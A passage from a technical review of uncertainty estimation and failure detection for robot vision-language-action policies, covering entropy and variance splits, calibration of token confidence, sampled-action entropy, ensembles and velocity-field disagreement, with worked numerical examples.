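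On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch did better, with an error of 0.248. Its epistemic estimate closely tracked the size of the training set and barely correlated with label noise (0.015). But its aleatoric estimate, which should not depend on the size of the training set, had a correlation of 0.947 with it. The direction of this dependence is also unpredictable. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate rose with more data, whereas Wimmer and colleagues found that it fell.

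Fine-tuning appears to make separation harder. De Jong and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies on CIFAR-10. The error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch, and the epistemic estimate followed label noise almost perfectly. VLAs may have the same problem because engineers usually adapt them from pretrained models, but these experiments didn't test a robot policy. The error also describes averages over whole datasets, so a low value doesn't guarantee a correct split for an individual input.

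Later work has not removed the entanglement. In September 2026, Christensen and colleagues withheld three of ten image classes from training and used each term to detect them. The aleatoric term often did better than the epistemic term, although the epistemic term should be better at this task. Adding networks to the ensemble improved detection with both terms but did not clearly separate the two.

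### Combinations that a finite ensemble cannot reach

Part of the overlap comes from arithmetic. Christensen and colleagues worked out which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty N equally weighted models can produce under the entropy split.

Suppose five models each assign a probability of 1 to either left or right, so aleatoric uncertainty is zero. They can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so epistemic uncertainty can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats. If 2% of all plausible models assign a probability of 1 to right and the rest assign it to left, epistemic uncertainty is 0.098 nats and aleatoric uncertainty is still zero. Five models can produce the same average prediction only if at least one assigns some probability to both directions. Their uncertainties come closest to those of the full set when four models give right a probability of zero and the fifth gives it 10%. Aleatoric uncertainty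 is then 0.065 nats and epistemic uncertainty 0.033, so most of the uncertainty appears aleatoric even though in the full set it came entirely from disagreement between models.

The gaps close as aleatoric uncertainty rises. Only one model is unsure along the edge of the unreachable region. Its entropy is at most ln 2 for a choice between two actions, so the average over N models is at most ln 2 / N. With five models, this limit is 0.139 nats, roughly the entropy of a two-way choice made with 97% confidence. Below this limit, the aleatoric and epistemic terms constrain each other, and when both are close to zero, the aleatoric term must be larger.

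Christensen and colleagues prove that this edge is the true boundary when there are two possible outputs. For more than two, they conjecture it based on simulations, so the ln 2 / N limit on the unreachable region is also unproved in that case. They prove, for any number of outputs, which values are possible when every model is certain.

The limit partly explains epistemic collapse, the tendency of the epistemic term to shrink in larger networks. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, both terms shrank, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest network. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and for confident predictions the aleatoric term must exceed the epistemic one.

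Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share, as the theory predicts. However, small ensembles also underestimate the epistemic term, and after a correction for this bias, the term's average hardly changed with the number of networks. Christensen and colleagues also cite a possible cause of collapse other than the limit. A large network may work like an average of many smaller ones, which would make separately trained copies disagree less. The scores can still be useful when the epistemic share is smaller, since the larger networks were better at detecting the withheld classes. The analysis covers only the entropy split, so it does not apply to the variance split that Lee and Har use.

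### Defences of the distinction

Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues defend the split in a 2026 position paper, whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable". According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), they attribute the split's problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Two of them, Sale and Hüllermeier, also worked on the critique by Wimmer and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, because one can reject mutual information as a measure and still believe that ignorance differs from noise. Young's example does not refute that belief either, but it forces anyone who holds it to give up one of the two definitions.

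Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the split breaks down because two terms cannot cover everything researchers want to describe: how uncertain a model is, how that uncertainty would change with more data, how well the model predicts, and how much the data vary. As a result, different researchers use the same term for different quantities.

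Alamri and colleagues offer a way to choose between formulas by deriving the two uncertainty terms from a loss function. A logarithmic loss leads to the entropy split and a squared loss to the variance split, so these splits disagree because they come from different losses. The derivation also produces a third term, bias, which is the distance between the models' average prediction and the truth.

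Neither split accounts for bias when all the models are wrong in the same way. If every model gives left a probability of 0.99 but the correct behaviour is to go right 99% of the time, the bias is 0.98 × ln 99 = 4.50 nats, while the other two terms add up to 0.056 nats. Computing the bias requires knowing the correct behaviour, so the derivation gives no way to detect such failures. It also does not show which data would reduce the epistemic term.

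*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) offers another defence of the split, a practical one. It adjusts an ensemble of classifiers with two constants. The first divides every model's raw outputs, which makes each model more or less confident. The second scales the distance between each model's raw outputs and the ensemble average, which changes how much the models disagree. *JUCAL* searches for the pair that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in held-out data. The usual correction has only one constant, so it cannot make an ensemble both more confident on familiar inputs and less confident on unfamiliar ones.

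In text classification tests, JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. With JUCAL, the system also had to list up to 20% fewer labels to be reasonably sure of including the correct one. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL outperformed 50 with the single-constant correction. With 50 models, training on the full data instead of a tenth of it lowered the epistemic estimate on all six datasets but had no consistent effect on the aleatoric estimate.

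These results show that adjusting confidence and disagreement separately is useful. They do not answer Young's objection, because Heiss and colleagues still define epistemic uncertainty as reducible by more data, and their test with a tenth of the data compares only different amounts of the same kind of data. If every model in an ensemble gives left and right equal probability for the black cup, as Young proves can happen after long training, the models do not disagree, so scaling their disagreement by the second constant has no effect.

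*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty from different parts of a model. The classifier first predicts readable attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict the overall rating. Five small networks predict each attribute, and the variance between them is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from another output, trained to predict how often human annotators could not tell whether the attribute was present.

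On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score correlated at 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. When the researchers removed the specially trained output, this correlation fell to 0.356, while the epistemic score's correlation with errors stayed at about 0.29. The separation therefore depends on a new source of information and redefines "aleatoric" as disagreement among people. Human disagreement is a reasonable stand-in for ambiguity in a review, but not for the chance that a wet cup slips. The two scores also may not be independent, even with separate outputs, because both depend on the same frozen text encoder.

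Mukherjee and colleagues also split the reviews into four groups by whether each score was above or below its median. The classifier's accuracy in each group was as follows.

| | Low aleatoric score | High aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic score | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic score | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy was lower when the networks disagreed but higher when the text was ambiguous to people, so adding the two scores to make one alarm would partly cancel out the useful signal.

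## Confidence, entropy and action spread from a single policy

A single policy has no epistemic term under either formula, but it still produces numbers that look like measures of uncertainty. Engineers often use these numbers to monitor robots because doing so requires no second model and, in policies that output tokens, almost no extra computation.

### From raw outputs to confidence

A policy that outputs tokens first computes a raw number, or logit, for every bin. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

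p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose only three bins for the arm's vertical movement have a realistic chance, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The arm uses the first bin, with a softmax confidence of 0.67. The entropy of the three probabilities, called the token entropy, is 0.83 nats.

Confidence depends only on the chosen bin's probability, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. At a confidence of 0.67, the entropy would be 0.64 nats if the remaining third were all on one other bin, and 2.49 nats if it were spread evenly over the other 255 bins that OpenVLA has for each coordinate.

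A complete action takes seven tokens. The probability of the sequence is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If one token has a probability of 0.67 and the other six have 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.49, although the mean of the seven is 0.91. The product shrinks as the sequence gets longer. With every token at 0.95, it is 0.70 for one action and 0.003 for a chunk of 16 actions. Averages are therefore easier to compare between policies.

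### What training puts into these numbers

For each demonstrated action, the training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's bin. If 70% of demonstrators go left and 30% go right, the average loss is 0.61 nats for a model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.76 nats for one that predicts 0.9 and 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often the demonstrators chose each action. In familiar situations, confidence and entropy therefore measure how much the demonstrated actions varied. Lee and Har note that the same is largely true of the spread among samples from a flow-matching policy.

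In a situation the demonstrations don't cover, the network extrapolates its probabilities, and the resulting distribution may be nearly flat or very sharp. Keller and colleagues note that single-model scores can still correlate with demonstration coverage, either because of tendencies built into trained networks or because estimates of aleatoric uncertainty become unreliable far from the training data. They call this correlation indirect because the scores do not represent epistemic uncertainty, even when they happen to track it.

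### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. The engineer chooses T to fit held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the bins by probability stays the same, so a robot that always takes the most probable bin moves as before.

Platt scaling adjusts the final score c instead:

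g(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

The engineer fits α and β to held-out rollouts with known outcomes, so the result estimates the chance of success even if c measured only confidence in an action. In the earlier calibration example, attempts with 80% confidence succeeded 60% of the time and those with 40% confidence succeeded 40% of the time. With α = 2.03 and β = −1.22, Platt scaling lowers 80% to 60% and leaves 40% unchanged, which removes the 10-point calibration error.

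The AUROC is 0.60 both before and after Platt scaling. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the rollouts, and Platt scaling applies an increasing function, which preserves that ranking. Platt scaling can therefore correct a policy that is too confident overall, but it cannot help an alarm better distinguish failures from successes.

When there are more than two bins, temperature scaling can change which of two outputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one output has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has 0.5 on one bin and 0.05 on each of ten others. With T = 0.5, the first confidence rises to 0.69 and the second to 0.91, so their order reverses.

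### Softmax confidence as a forecast of success

Zollo and Zemel tested how well softmax confidence predicts success in four VLAs that output tokens: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They used versions of each model fine-tuned for four task suites in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Three suites vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal, and the fourth, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks. They also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite, with 500 trials each. They measured confidence as the mean probability of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement.

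The calibration error ranged from 4.6 points, for MolmoAct on the object suite, to 38.1 points, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of trials. OpenVLA and MolmoAct were generally better calibrated on suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern. NORA succeeded in 96% of trials on the object suite but had an error of 21 points, which must have come mostly from underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that token probabilities may be less closely linked to success in UniVLA and NORA because their tokens are compressed codes for movements rather than bins for individual coordinates.

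They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. A constant forecast that gives every trial the suite's overall success rate, p, would score p(1 − p). For OpenVLA on the spatial suite, that is 0.142, compared with 0.150 for the model's own confidence. The constant forecast would have scored better in all 22 combinations. It uses a success rate that is known only after the trials, but the result still shows that confidence before the first movement was a poor forecast of individual trials.

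A low calibration error can be misleading, as the rules for combining token probabilities show. Averaged over all models and suites, the mean of the token probabilities had the lowest calibration error, at 13.7 points, compared with 14.8 for the largest probability and 27.0 for the smallest. For UniVLA, however, the largest probability was best, with an error of 4.9 points instead of 12.3. UniVLA failed in 4.4% of trials on average, so always reporting 100% confidence would have given an error of 4.4 points. For the other three models, the error of the largest probability matched the average failure rate almost exactly, so this rule was in effect giving a confidence near 100% every time.

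#### Changes during a rollout

Confidence became more informative once the robot was moving. Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites, at each percentage of the rollout's length. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or worsened. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts was also usually largest around the middle.

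The later decline occurs because confidence measures how certain the policy is about its next action rather than how likely the task is to succeed. After the arm has knocked a bottle over, the chance of success may be zero, but the policy can still assign high confidence to its next movement. Averaging all the confidence values so far separated failures from successes better, as measured by the Brier score, but usually increased the calibration error. Near the end of the rollouts, even the group with the lowest average confidence had high confidence, yet almost none of its rollouts succeeded.

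Zollo and Zemel illustrate a possible use with the instruction "put the wine bottle on the rack". The robot would stop if its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper was near an object. This rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over in one rollout, but would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded in another. The stages were defined as percentages of the finished rollout. A working robot doesn't know in advance how long a rollout will last, so a real monitor would have to estimate progress.

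#### Rewording the instruction

Confidence also depends on the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction and averaged the confidence over them, but the robot carried out only the actions for the original wording. This prompt ensemble reduced OpenVLA's calibration error from 8.8 to 5.3 points on the spatial suite, from 6.0 to 3.6 on the object suite and from 15.1 to 11.6 on the goal suite. On the spatial suite, the other three models' calibration error changed by less than a point, and MolmoAct's rose slightly.

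OpenVLA's Brier scores improved much less, from 0.150 to 0.145 on the spatial suite, so the gain was mostly in the overall level of confidence. Depending on the suite, only 10% to 43% of the paraphrases produced exactly the same planned first movement as the original instruction, although most differences were small. Since the weights stay the same, a prompt ensemble measures sensitivity to wording rather than disagreement between plausible models.

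#### Scaling each action dimension separately

A single average also hides differences between the seven numbers, or dimensions, in an action. Some dimensions had up to twice the calibration error of others, and none was consistently the best or worst. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate α and β for each dimension and averaged the seven results. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits, each with 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing. Separate scaling consistently gave a lower calibration error than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases.

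Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, this method can change which rollouts look riskiest. An action with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 in its two dimensions has the same average as one with 0.6 and 0.8, but it scores higher if the first dimension has more weight. The study measured only the effect on calibration, and only in simulation, mostly under conditions similar to the training data.

### Brief spikes in long rollouts

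An alarm for a whole rollout has to combine hundreds of token entropies, and a plain average can hide a brief spike. Suppose a failed rollout of 300 steps has an entropy of 2.0 nats during the 30 steps when the gripper misses the cup, and 0.2 nats during the rest. Its average is 0.38 nats, so by this measure it looks less risky than a successful rollout with a steady entropy of 0.45 nats.

In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues replaced the overall average with the highest average in any window of consecutive steps. With a 70-step window, the failed rollout in the example scores 0.97 and the successful one still scores 0.45. They evaluated this on OpenVLA with 500 rollouts from each LIBERO suite, half for tuning and half for testing.

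They also tried two kinds of weighting. The first gives more weight to entropy at steps where the commanded movement reverses direction, since a shaking arm may be about to fail. The second weights each of the seven action dimensions separately. An automated search chose the dimension weights, the reversal weight and the window length to maximise AUROC on the tuning half. The AUROC on the test half was as follows.

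| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the rollout | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window, reversals weighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All settings tuned for each suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement came from the window. On LIBERO-10, where the plain average was slightly worse than chance, the window alone raised AUROC by 0.23. The single highest entropy in a rollout was a worse predictor of failure than the plain average, because successful rollouts also contain short, harmless spikes. On LIBERO-10, windows of 50 to 90 steps, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best.

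Some of this gain may come from failed rollouts being longer, since a maximum over more windows tends to be higher even if the policy is no less certain at any moment.

The tuned weights make sense mechanically. The search gave the gripper the highest permitted weight on all four suites, and gave the same weight to vertical movement on two suites and to the gripper's pitch on the other two. The case for direction reversals is weaker because the search gave them the lowest permitted weight on the object and goal suites, the opposite of what the method assumes.

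Tang and colleagues also applied the settings from the spatial suite to the other three. AUROC was 0.780 on the object suite, 0.819 on the goal suite and 0.715 on LIBERO-10, far better than the plain average. On the goal suite and LIBERO-10, this was slightly worse than the window with a fixed weight on reversals, so the extra tuning did not transfer reliably. Better ranking also did not always improve decisions. On the object suite, full tuning raised AUROC from 0.542 to 0.793, but accuracy at the chosen threshold fell from 74.4% to 69.2%.

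### Spread among sampled actions

The simplest score for flow-matching and diffusion policies is the sampled-action variance. The engineer samples several action chunks for the same observation, computes the variance across them for each future step and action dimension, and averages these variances.

Römer and colleagues developed action-chunk entropy because variance is misleading when several routes are valid. They draw B chunks, convert them to gripper positions and divide the space into cells. For each future step i, p_c is the fraction of the B positions that fall in cell c. The score adds up the entropies of the H steps in the chunk:

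S = Σ_i (−Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c), for i = 0 to H − 1

The width of each cell is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in successful calibration rollouts. Treating the steps separately keeps the number of samples manageable, because a histogram of entire chunks would have too many cells to fill. However, the score does not capture how positions at different steps depend on each other.

The bottle example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose the cells are 4 cm wide and the positions on each clear route all fall in one cell. The scores for a single future step are as follows.

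| Sampled sideways positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All on one route | 1 cm² | 0 bits |
| Half on each of two routes, 20 cm apart | 101 cm² | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly over a band 32 cm wide | 85 cm² | 3 bits |

The policy with two clear routes looks the most uncertain when measured by variance, but its entropy is close to that of the policy with one route. The policy with no clear route has the highest entropy. The entropy of two equally likely routes is 1 bit however far apart they are.

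The entropy depends on the cell size and the number of samples. It would be 5 bits in all three cases if the cells were small enough to separate all 32 samples, and zero if one cell covered the whole table. Entropy also can't show whether both routes are good, and it remains high wherever the demonstrators varied a lot. Such variation in successful calibration rollouts raises the conformal threshold, which makes real failures harder to catch.

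Römer and colleagues found that, across five tasks, action-chunk entropy alone detected 92% of failures but raised false alarms on 44% of successes. They chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across those same tasks, so results on a new task could be worse.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes other scores based on sampled actions, including cluster entropy, which groups similar samples and takes the entropy of the group sizes, and STAC, which compares two consecutive chunks over the future moments they share. STAC detects a policy that keeps changing its plan, but a normal decision can look the same. Just before the arm commits to a side of the bottle, half the samples go left and half go right, and just after, they all go left. In the three tasks of Römer and colleagues with the most varied valid behaviour, STAC caught between 9% and 49% of failures.

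Entropy is not always better than variance in practice. When Lee and Har moved objects in simulated tasks, variance had the higher AUROC on the spatial suite (0.943 against 0.837), and entropy had the higher one on the goal suite (0.885 against 0.848). They drew only five chunks per observation, which gives a coarse histogram, while Römer and colleagues drew between 30 and 256. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), action entropy gave a worse trade-off between task success and requests for help than a separately trained uncertainty predictor.

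### Learned variance and regression policies

A policy can also learn to output its own variance, which avoids repeated sampling. *LM-X* (Lou, Jing et al., 2026) adds this to a flow-matching VLA with about six billion parameters. At each generation step, a flow-matching policy predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy action chunk should change. LM-X predicts both a mean velocity v and a variance σ². Training applies Kendall and Gal's loss to the difference between v and the correct velocity, which is computed from a demonstrated action chunk and the starting noise.

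A robot needs the uncertainty of the final action, so LM-X carries the variance through the generation process. It starts at zero for a given draw of noise. After a step of size δ, the variance of the partly generated chunk x is approximately

Var(x) + (σδ)² + 2δ Cov(x, v)

The second term adds the new uncertainty from this step. The third accounts for how existing uncertainty in x affects the next velocity. The score is the final variance averaged over the action dimensions.

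Lou and colleagues state that this variance estimates the size of the policy's errors and does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. At the start of generation, the learned variance also includes the distance between the routes around the bottle, because x is pure noise and contains no information about which side the demonstrator chose.

LM-X was pretrained on more than 20,000 hours of robot data and compared with the same architecture trained only on data for each of seven real-robot tasks. One test was to identify the roughly 10% of action chunks with the largest errors. The area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.1 for random guessing, rose from 0.49 to 0.59 with pretraining. Early warnings were based on sudden increases in the variance rather than its level, with a threshold that gave false alarms on 10% of successful validation rollouts. The average warning came 1.54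 seconds before the failure began, compared with 0.93 seconds without pretraining.

These results show that pretraining improved the signal, but not that learned variance is better than other scores. The first test concerns errors in actions rather than failed tasks, and warning time doesn't measure how many failures the alarm caught. When one robot inserted a small part, the alarm came on while the arm was aiming and again as insertion began, then cleared once the part was in place, so the variance had identified difficult moments in a task that was going well.

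A deterministic regression policy provides none of these scores. It always returns the same action for a given observation, so the variance and entropy of its samples are both zero. Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width, so the distribution implied by training also has the same entropy for every observation. Engineers could add a variance output, but they would have to train it, and the policy would no longer be a plain regression model.

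### Confident repetition of a memorised movement

All these scores depend on one model's distribution of actions, so they miss failures in which that distribution is narrow and wrong. Suppose the box stood in the same place in all fifty green-cup demonstrations, and someone then moves it 20 cm. A policy that has learned to go to a fixed position instead of looking for the box may still give the old position a probability of 0.98. Its token entropy is low, a thousand sampled chunks all end in the same place, and a sliding window finds no spike. Platt scaling would map 0.98 to the success rate of similarly confident rollouts from before the box moved.

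This kind of memorisation is a known problem in VLAs. Lee and Har cite studies in which the models ignored the instruction and repeated familiar movements, and Keller and colleagues warn that high scores on LIBERO may partly reflect memorised layouts and instructions. Good results for a confidence score on the standard benchmark are therefore weak evidence that it would detect this failure.

On Lee and Har's object-handling tasks with shifted positions, the spread of sampled actions did not predict failure, and action-chunk entropy did even worse. Its AUROC was 0.428, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so an alarm would have worked better if triggered by low entropy rather than high.

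## Disagreement between models

When one policy reaches confidently for the box's old position, a second policy with the same training might reach somewhere else. This difference would show that the demonstrations did not determine what to do. Ensemble disagreement measures such differences, but its usefulness depends on how the engineer obtains the additional models.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same demonstrations but with different random starting weights and a different data order. During a rollout, all the networks receive the same camera image and instruction, and the uncertainty score is the variance or mutual information of their predictions. The robot can carry out one network's actions.

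Training pushes every member of the ensemble towards the demonstrated actions, so the members tend to agree in situations that resemble the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, each network extrapolates differently, depending on its starting weights and the order of its training data. After fifty demonstrations with a green cup, one member might reach for the handle of a black cup and another for its rim.

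Every member of an ensemble needs its own training run, memory and computing time. At two bytes per parameter, five copies of the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA would occupy 70 gigabytes. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, consider it too expensive to pretrain a large policy several times. They instead fine-tune separate copies of one pretrained policy on the same data, each in a different random order. The members then share whatever the policy learned in pretraining, including its mistakes.

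Even this shortcut takes a lot of compute. Keller and colleagues measured the compute needed for a second copy of SmolVLA, which has only about 550 million parameters. The copy's initial training took about four GPU-hours. In each of 15 later rounds of fine-tuning, updating the copy took 35 minutes and scoring the candidate situations took nine, which brought the total to about 15 GPU-hours.

Alternatives to a second training run can take longer. Römer and colleagues tried a Laplace approximation restricted to SmolVLA's last layer, which took about five hours per round, compared with 30 minutes for fine-tuning a second ensemble member. The approximation was also much worse at ranking tasks by the policy's success rate.

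### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training update, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same observation through the network many times with different units zeroed, and measure the spread of the outputs. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) describes the method as a practical approximation that takes much less computation than full Bayesian inference. It needs only one set of weights, but every sample requires another pass through the network.

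The spread depends on the dropout rate and on how many units contribute to the output. Suppose the last layer places the gripper 20 cm from the robot's base by adding 0.2 cm from each of 100 units. Dropout removes each unit with 10% probability and scales up the remaining ones to keep the average position at 20 cm. The standard deviation is then 0.67 cm. If four units contributed 5 cm each instead, it would be 3.3 cm. With a dropout rate of 50%, the standard deviations would be 2 cm for 100 units and 10 cm for four.

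The spread therefore depends on how many units contribute to the output and on the dropout rate the engineer chooses. More demonstrations reduce the spread only if they change how the network computes the position. Lee and Har also object on practical grounds that the method does not directly suit VLAs pretrained without dropout. Removing units from such a network would test how well it works with units missing, a condition absent from its training.

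### Comparing the velocities of two policies

Disagreement is harder to measure between policies that generate actions from noise, since the noise alone can make two finished action chunks differ. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which Römer and colleagues developed for flow-matching policies, instead compares the velocities that two policies predict during generation. VFD starts one policy from random noise and follows its path. At each partly generated chunk along the way, it computes the velocity each policy predicts and squares the length of the difference. Identical policies predict the same velocity for the same chunk, so they score zero even when their finished actions vary widely.

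Römer and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of these differences equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions of actions:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s / (1 − s)] E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds

Here s is the progress of generation, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). The velocities of the two policies are u₁ and u₂, and E is the average over policy 1's partly generated chunks x_s.

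In the proof, the divergence starts at zero because both policies draw from the same noise. Its growth rate during generation is the average product of the policies' difference in velocity and their difference in the slope of the log-probability. In standard flow matching, which connects noise to demonstrated actions along straight lines, that slope is (su − x) / (1 − s). Subtracting one policy's slope from the other's cancels x and leaves s / (1 − s) times the difference in velocity, so the product is the squared difference in velocity multiplied by the weight in the formula.

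In the bottle example, if one policy always passes 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the divergence is 20² / (2 × 1²) = 200 nats. If their routes are only 2 mm apart, it is 0.02 nats. Mutual information between two models never exceeds 0.693 nats, however far apart their routes are. The average divergence over pairs of policies is an approximate upper bound on mutual information, but a very loose one here. VFD can rank situations, but its value does not measure epistemic uncertainty in nats.

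The proof applies to velocities that correspond exactly to some distribution of actions, and a trained network only approximates such velocities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, stated the theorem directly for trained networks in its June 2026 version. The October version states it for exact velocities and treats its use with trained networks as an approximation.

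With ten generation steps, the weight s / (1 − s) rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last. Early chunks are mostly noise, so differences between models at those steps are weak evidence about the final action. Dropping the later steps from the calculation reduced accuracy more than dropping the earlier ones. With four policies, a single comparison at s = 0.8 was as accurate as comparing at four different steps.

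### Failure detection with a second policy

In the October 2026 version, the source of all figures below, Römer and colleagues test VFD as a failure alarm in three settings. In Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target under the same conditions as in training. LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the camera or adding sensor noise. In the third setting, a real arm does tasks such as stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background. They use two policies and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the highest scores in successful calibration rollouts.

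| | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that succeeded | 20% | 49% | 56% |
| Failures caught by VFD | 38% | 92% | 60% |
| False alarms on successes | 11% | 34% | 13% |
| Balanced accuracy of VFD | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy of action-chunk entropy | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

VFD's average balanced accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for action-chunk entropy and 0.64 for the best competing method, which looks for unfamiliar observations. Results varied widely between settings. On the real robot, VFD caught 86% of failures in the task of placing a bowl on a plate, but only 30% in the drawer task. When the camera moved in LIBERO-Plus, action-chunk entropy was slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.72. VFD's false-alarm rate on LIBERO-Plus was 34%, far above the intended 10%, because successful rollouts in altered scenes also raise disagreement.

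VFD was least accurate on Push-T, the only setting without a distribution shift. The policies had trained on just 50 demonstrations and failed in 80% of rollouts, but disagreement was not unusually high in most of these failures.

Römer and colleagues also measured the trade-off between accuracy and computing time on the real-robot rollouts. Generating an action chunk took 170 milliseconds without monitoring.

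| Source of disagreement | Comparison steps | Chunks per comparison | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained policies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two trained policies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two trained policies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a randomly altered copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The last two rows differ only in where the second model comes from. Replacing a separately trained policy with a copy that had random noise in its weights lowered balanced accuracy by just 0.02. However, the copy's 0.68 was the highest accuracy across the noise strengths tested, and accuracy fell below 0.46 when the noise in the vision-language part of the policy was too strong.

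### Perturbing the weights of one policy

Perturbation-based failure detection, from Lee and Har, uses only randomly altered copies. The method adds a random matrix to selected weight matrices of a finished policy:

ΔW = (σ / √d) A Bᵀ

The strength σ sets the size of the change, and d is the number of inputs to the weight matrix. A and B are tall, narrow matrices with 64 columns each, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Their product has a rank of at most 64, so it changes the layer's output in at most 64 independent directions. This saves memory because, for a square matrix with 2,048 rows, A and B together need about 262,000 random numbers, while a full perturbation would need about 4.2 million.

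In π0.5, Lee and Har alter one matrix in every layer of the vision-language part except the first. They leave the part that generates actions unchanged because they want to test how well the policy understands the scene.

1. Draw four random perturbations and keep them for the whole rollout, so that each altered copy behaves consistently.
2. At each replanning step, generate one chunk from the original policy and one from each copy, all from the same starting noise.
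3. Compute the variance across the five chunks for every future step and action dimension, and average these variances.
4. Average the result over the last five replanning steps and compare it with a conformal threshold.

The robot carries out only the original policy's actions. The method also works for deterministic regression policies. With OpenVLA-OFT on the standard long tasks, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.958 at the best strength.

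Lee and Har expect the copies to agree where the training data constrain the policy well and to diverge elsewhere. But the copies are not samples from a posterior, since nobody checks whether they still fit the demonstrations. The score measures how sensitive the action is to small changes in the weights, and whether that sensitivity reflects missing knowledge has to be tested.

#### Choosing the strength

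The method requires no training, but Lee and Har chose σ by comparing AUROC on rollouts that included failures. In simulation, they used the standard LIBERO-10 tasks, where π0.5 succeeded 95.4% of the time, and selected σ = 0.6. On the real robot, they used 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts with the green cup:

| Strength σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

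At σ = 0.30, half the strength that worked best in simulation, the ranking was worse than chance. A strength chosen for one version of π0.5 may therefore not suit another, and a team without recorded failures would have no direct way to tell that it had chosen badly.

### Varying the weights or the noise

Lee and Har compare weight perturbation with ordinary action sampling, which is the cleanest available test of whether disagreement between models predicts failure better than the spread within one model. Both scores use five chunks from π0.5, with the same variance formula, averaging over time and rollouts. The chunks differ only in starting noise under sampling and only in model weights under perturbation.

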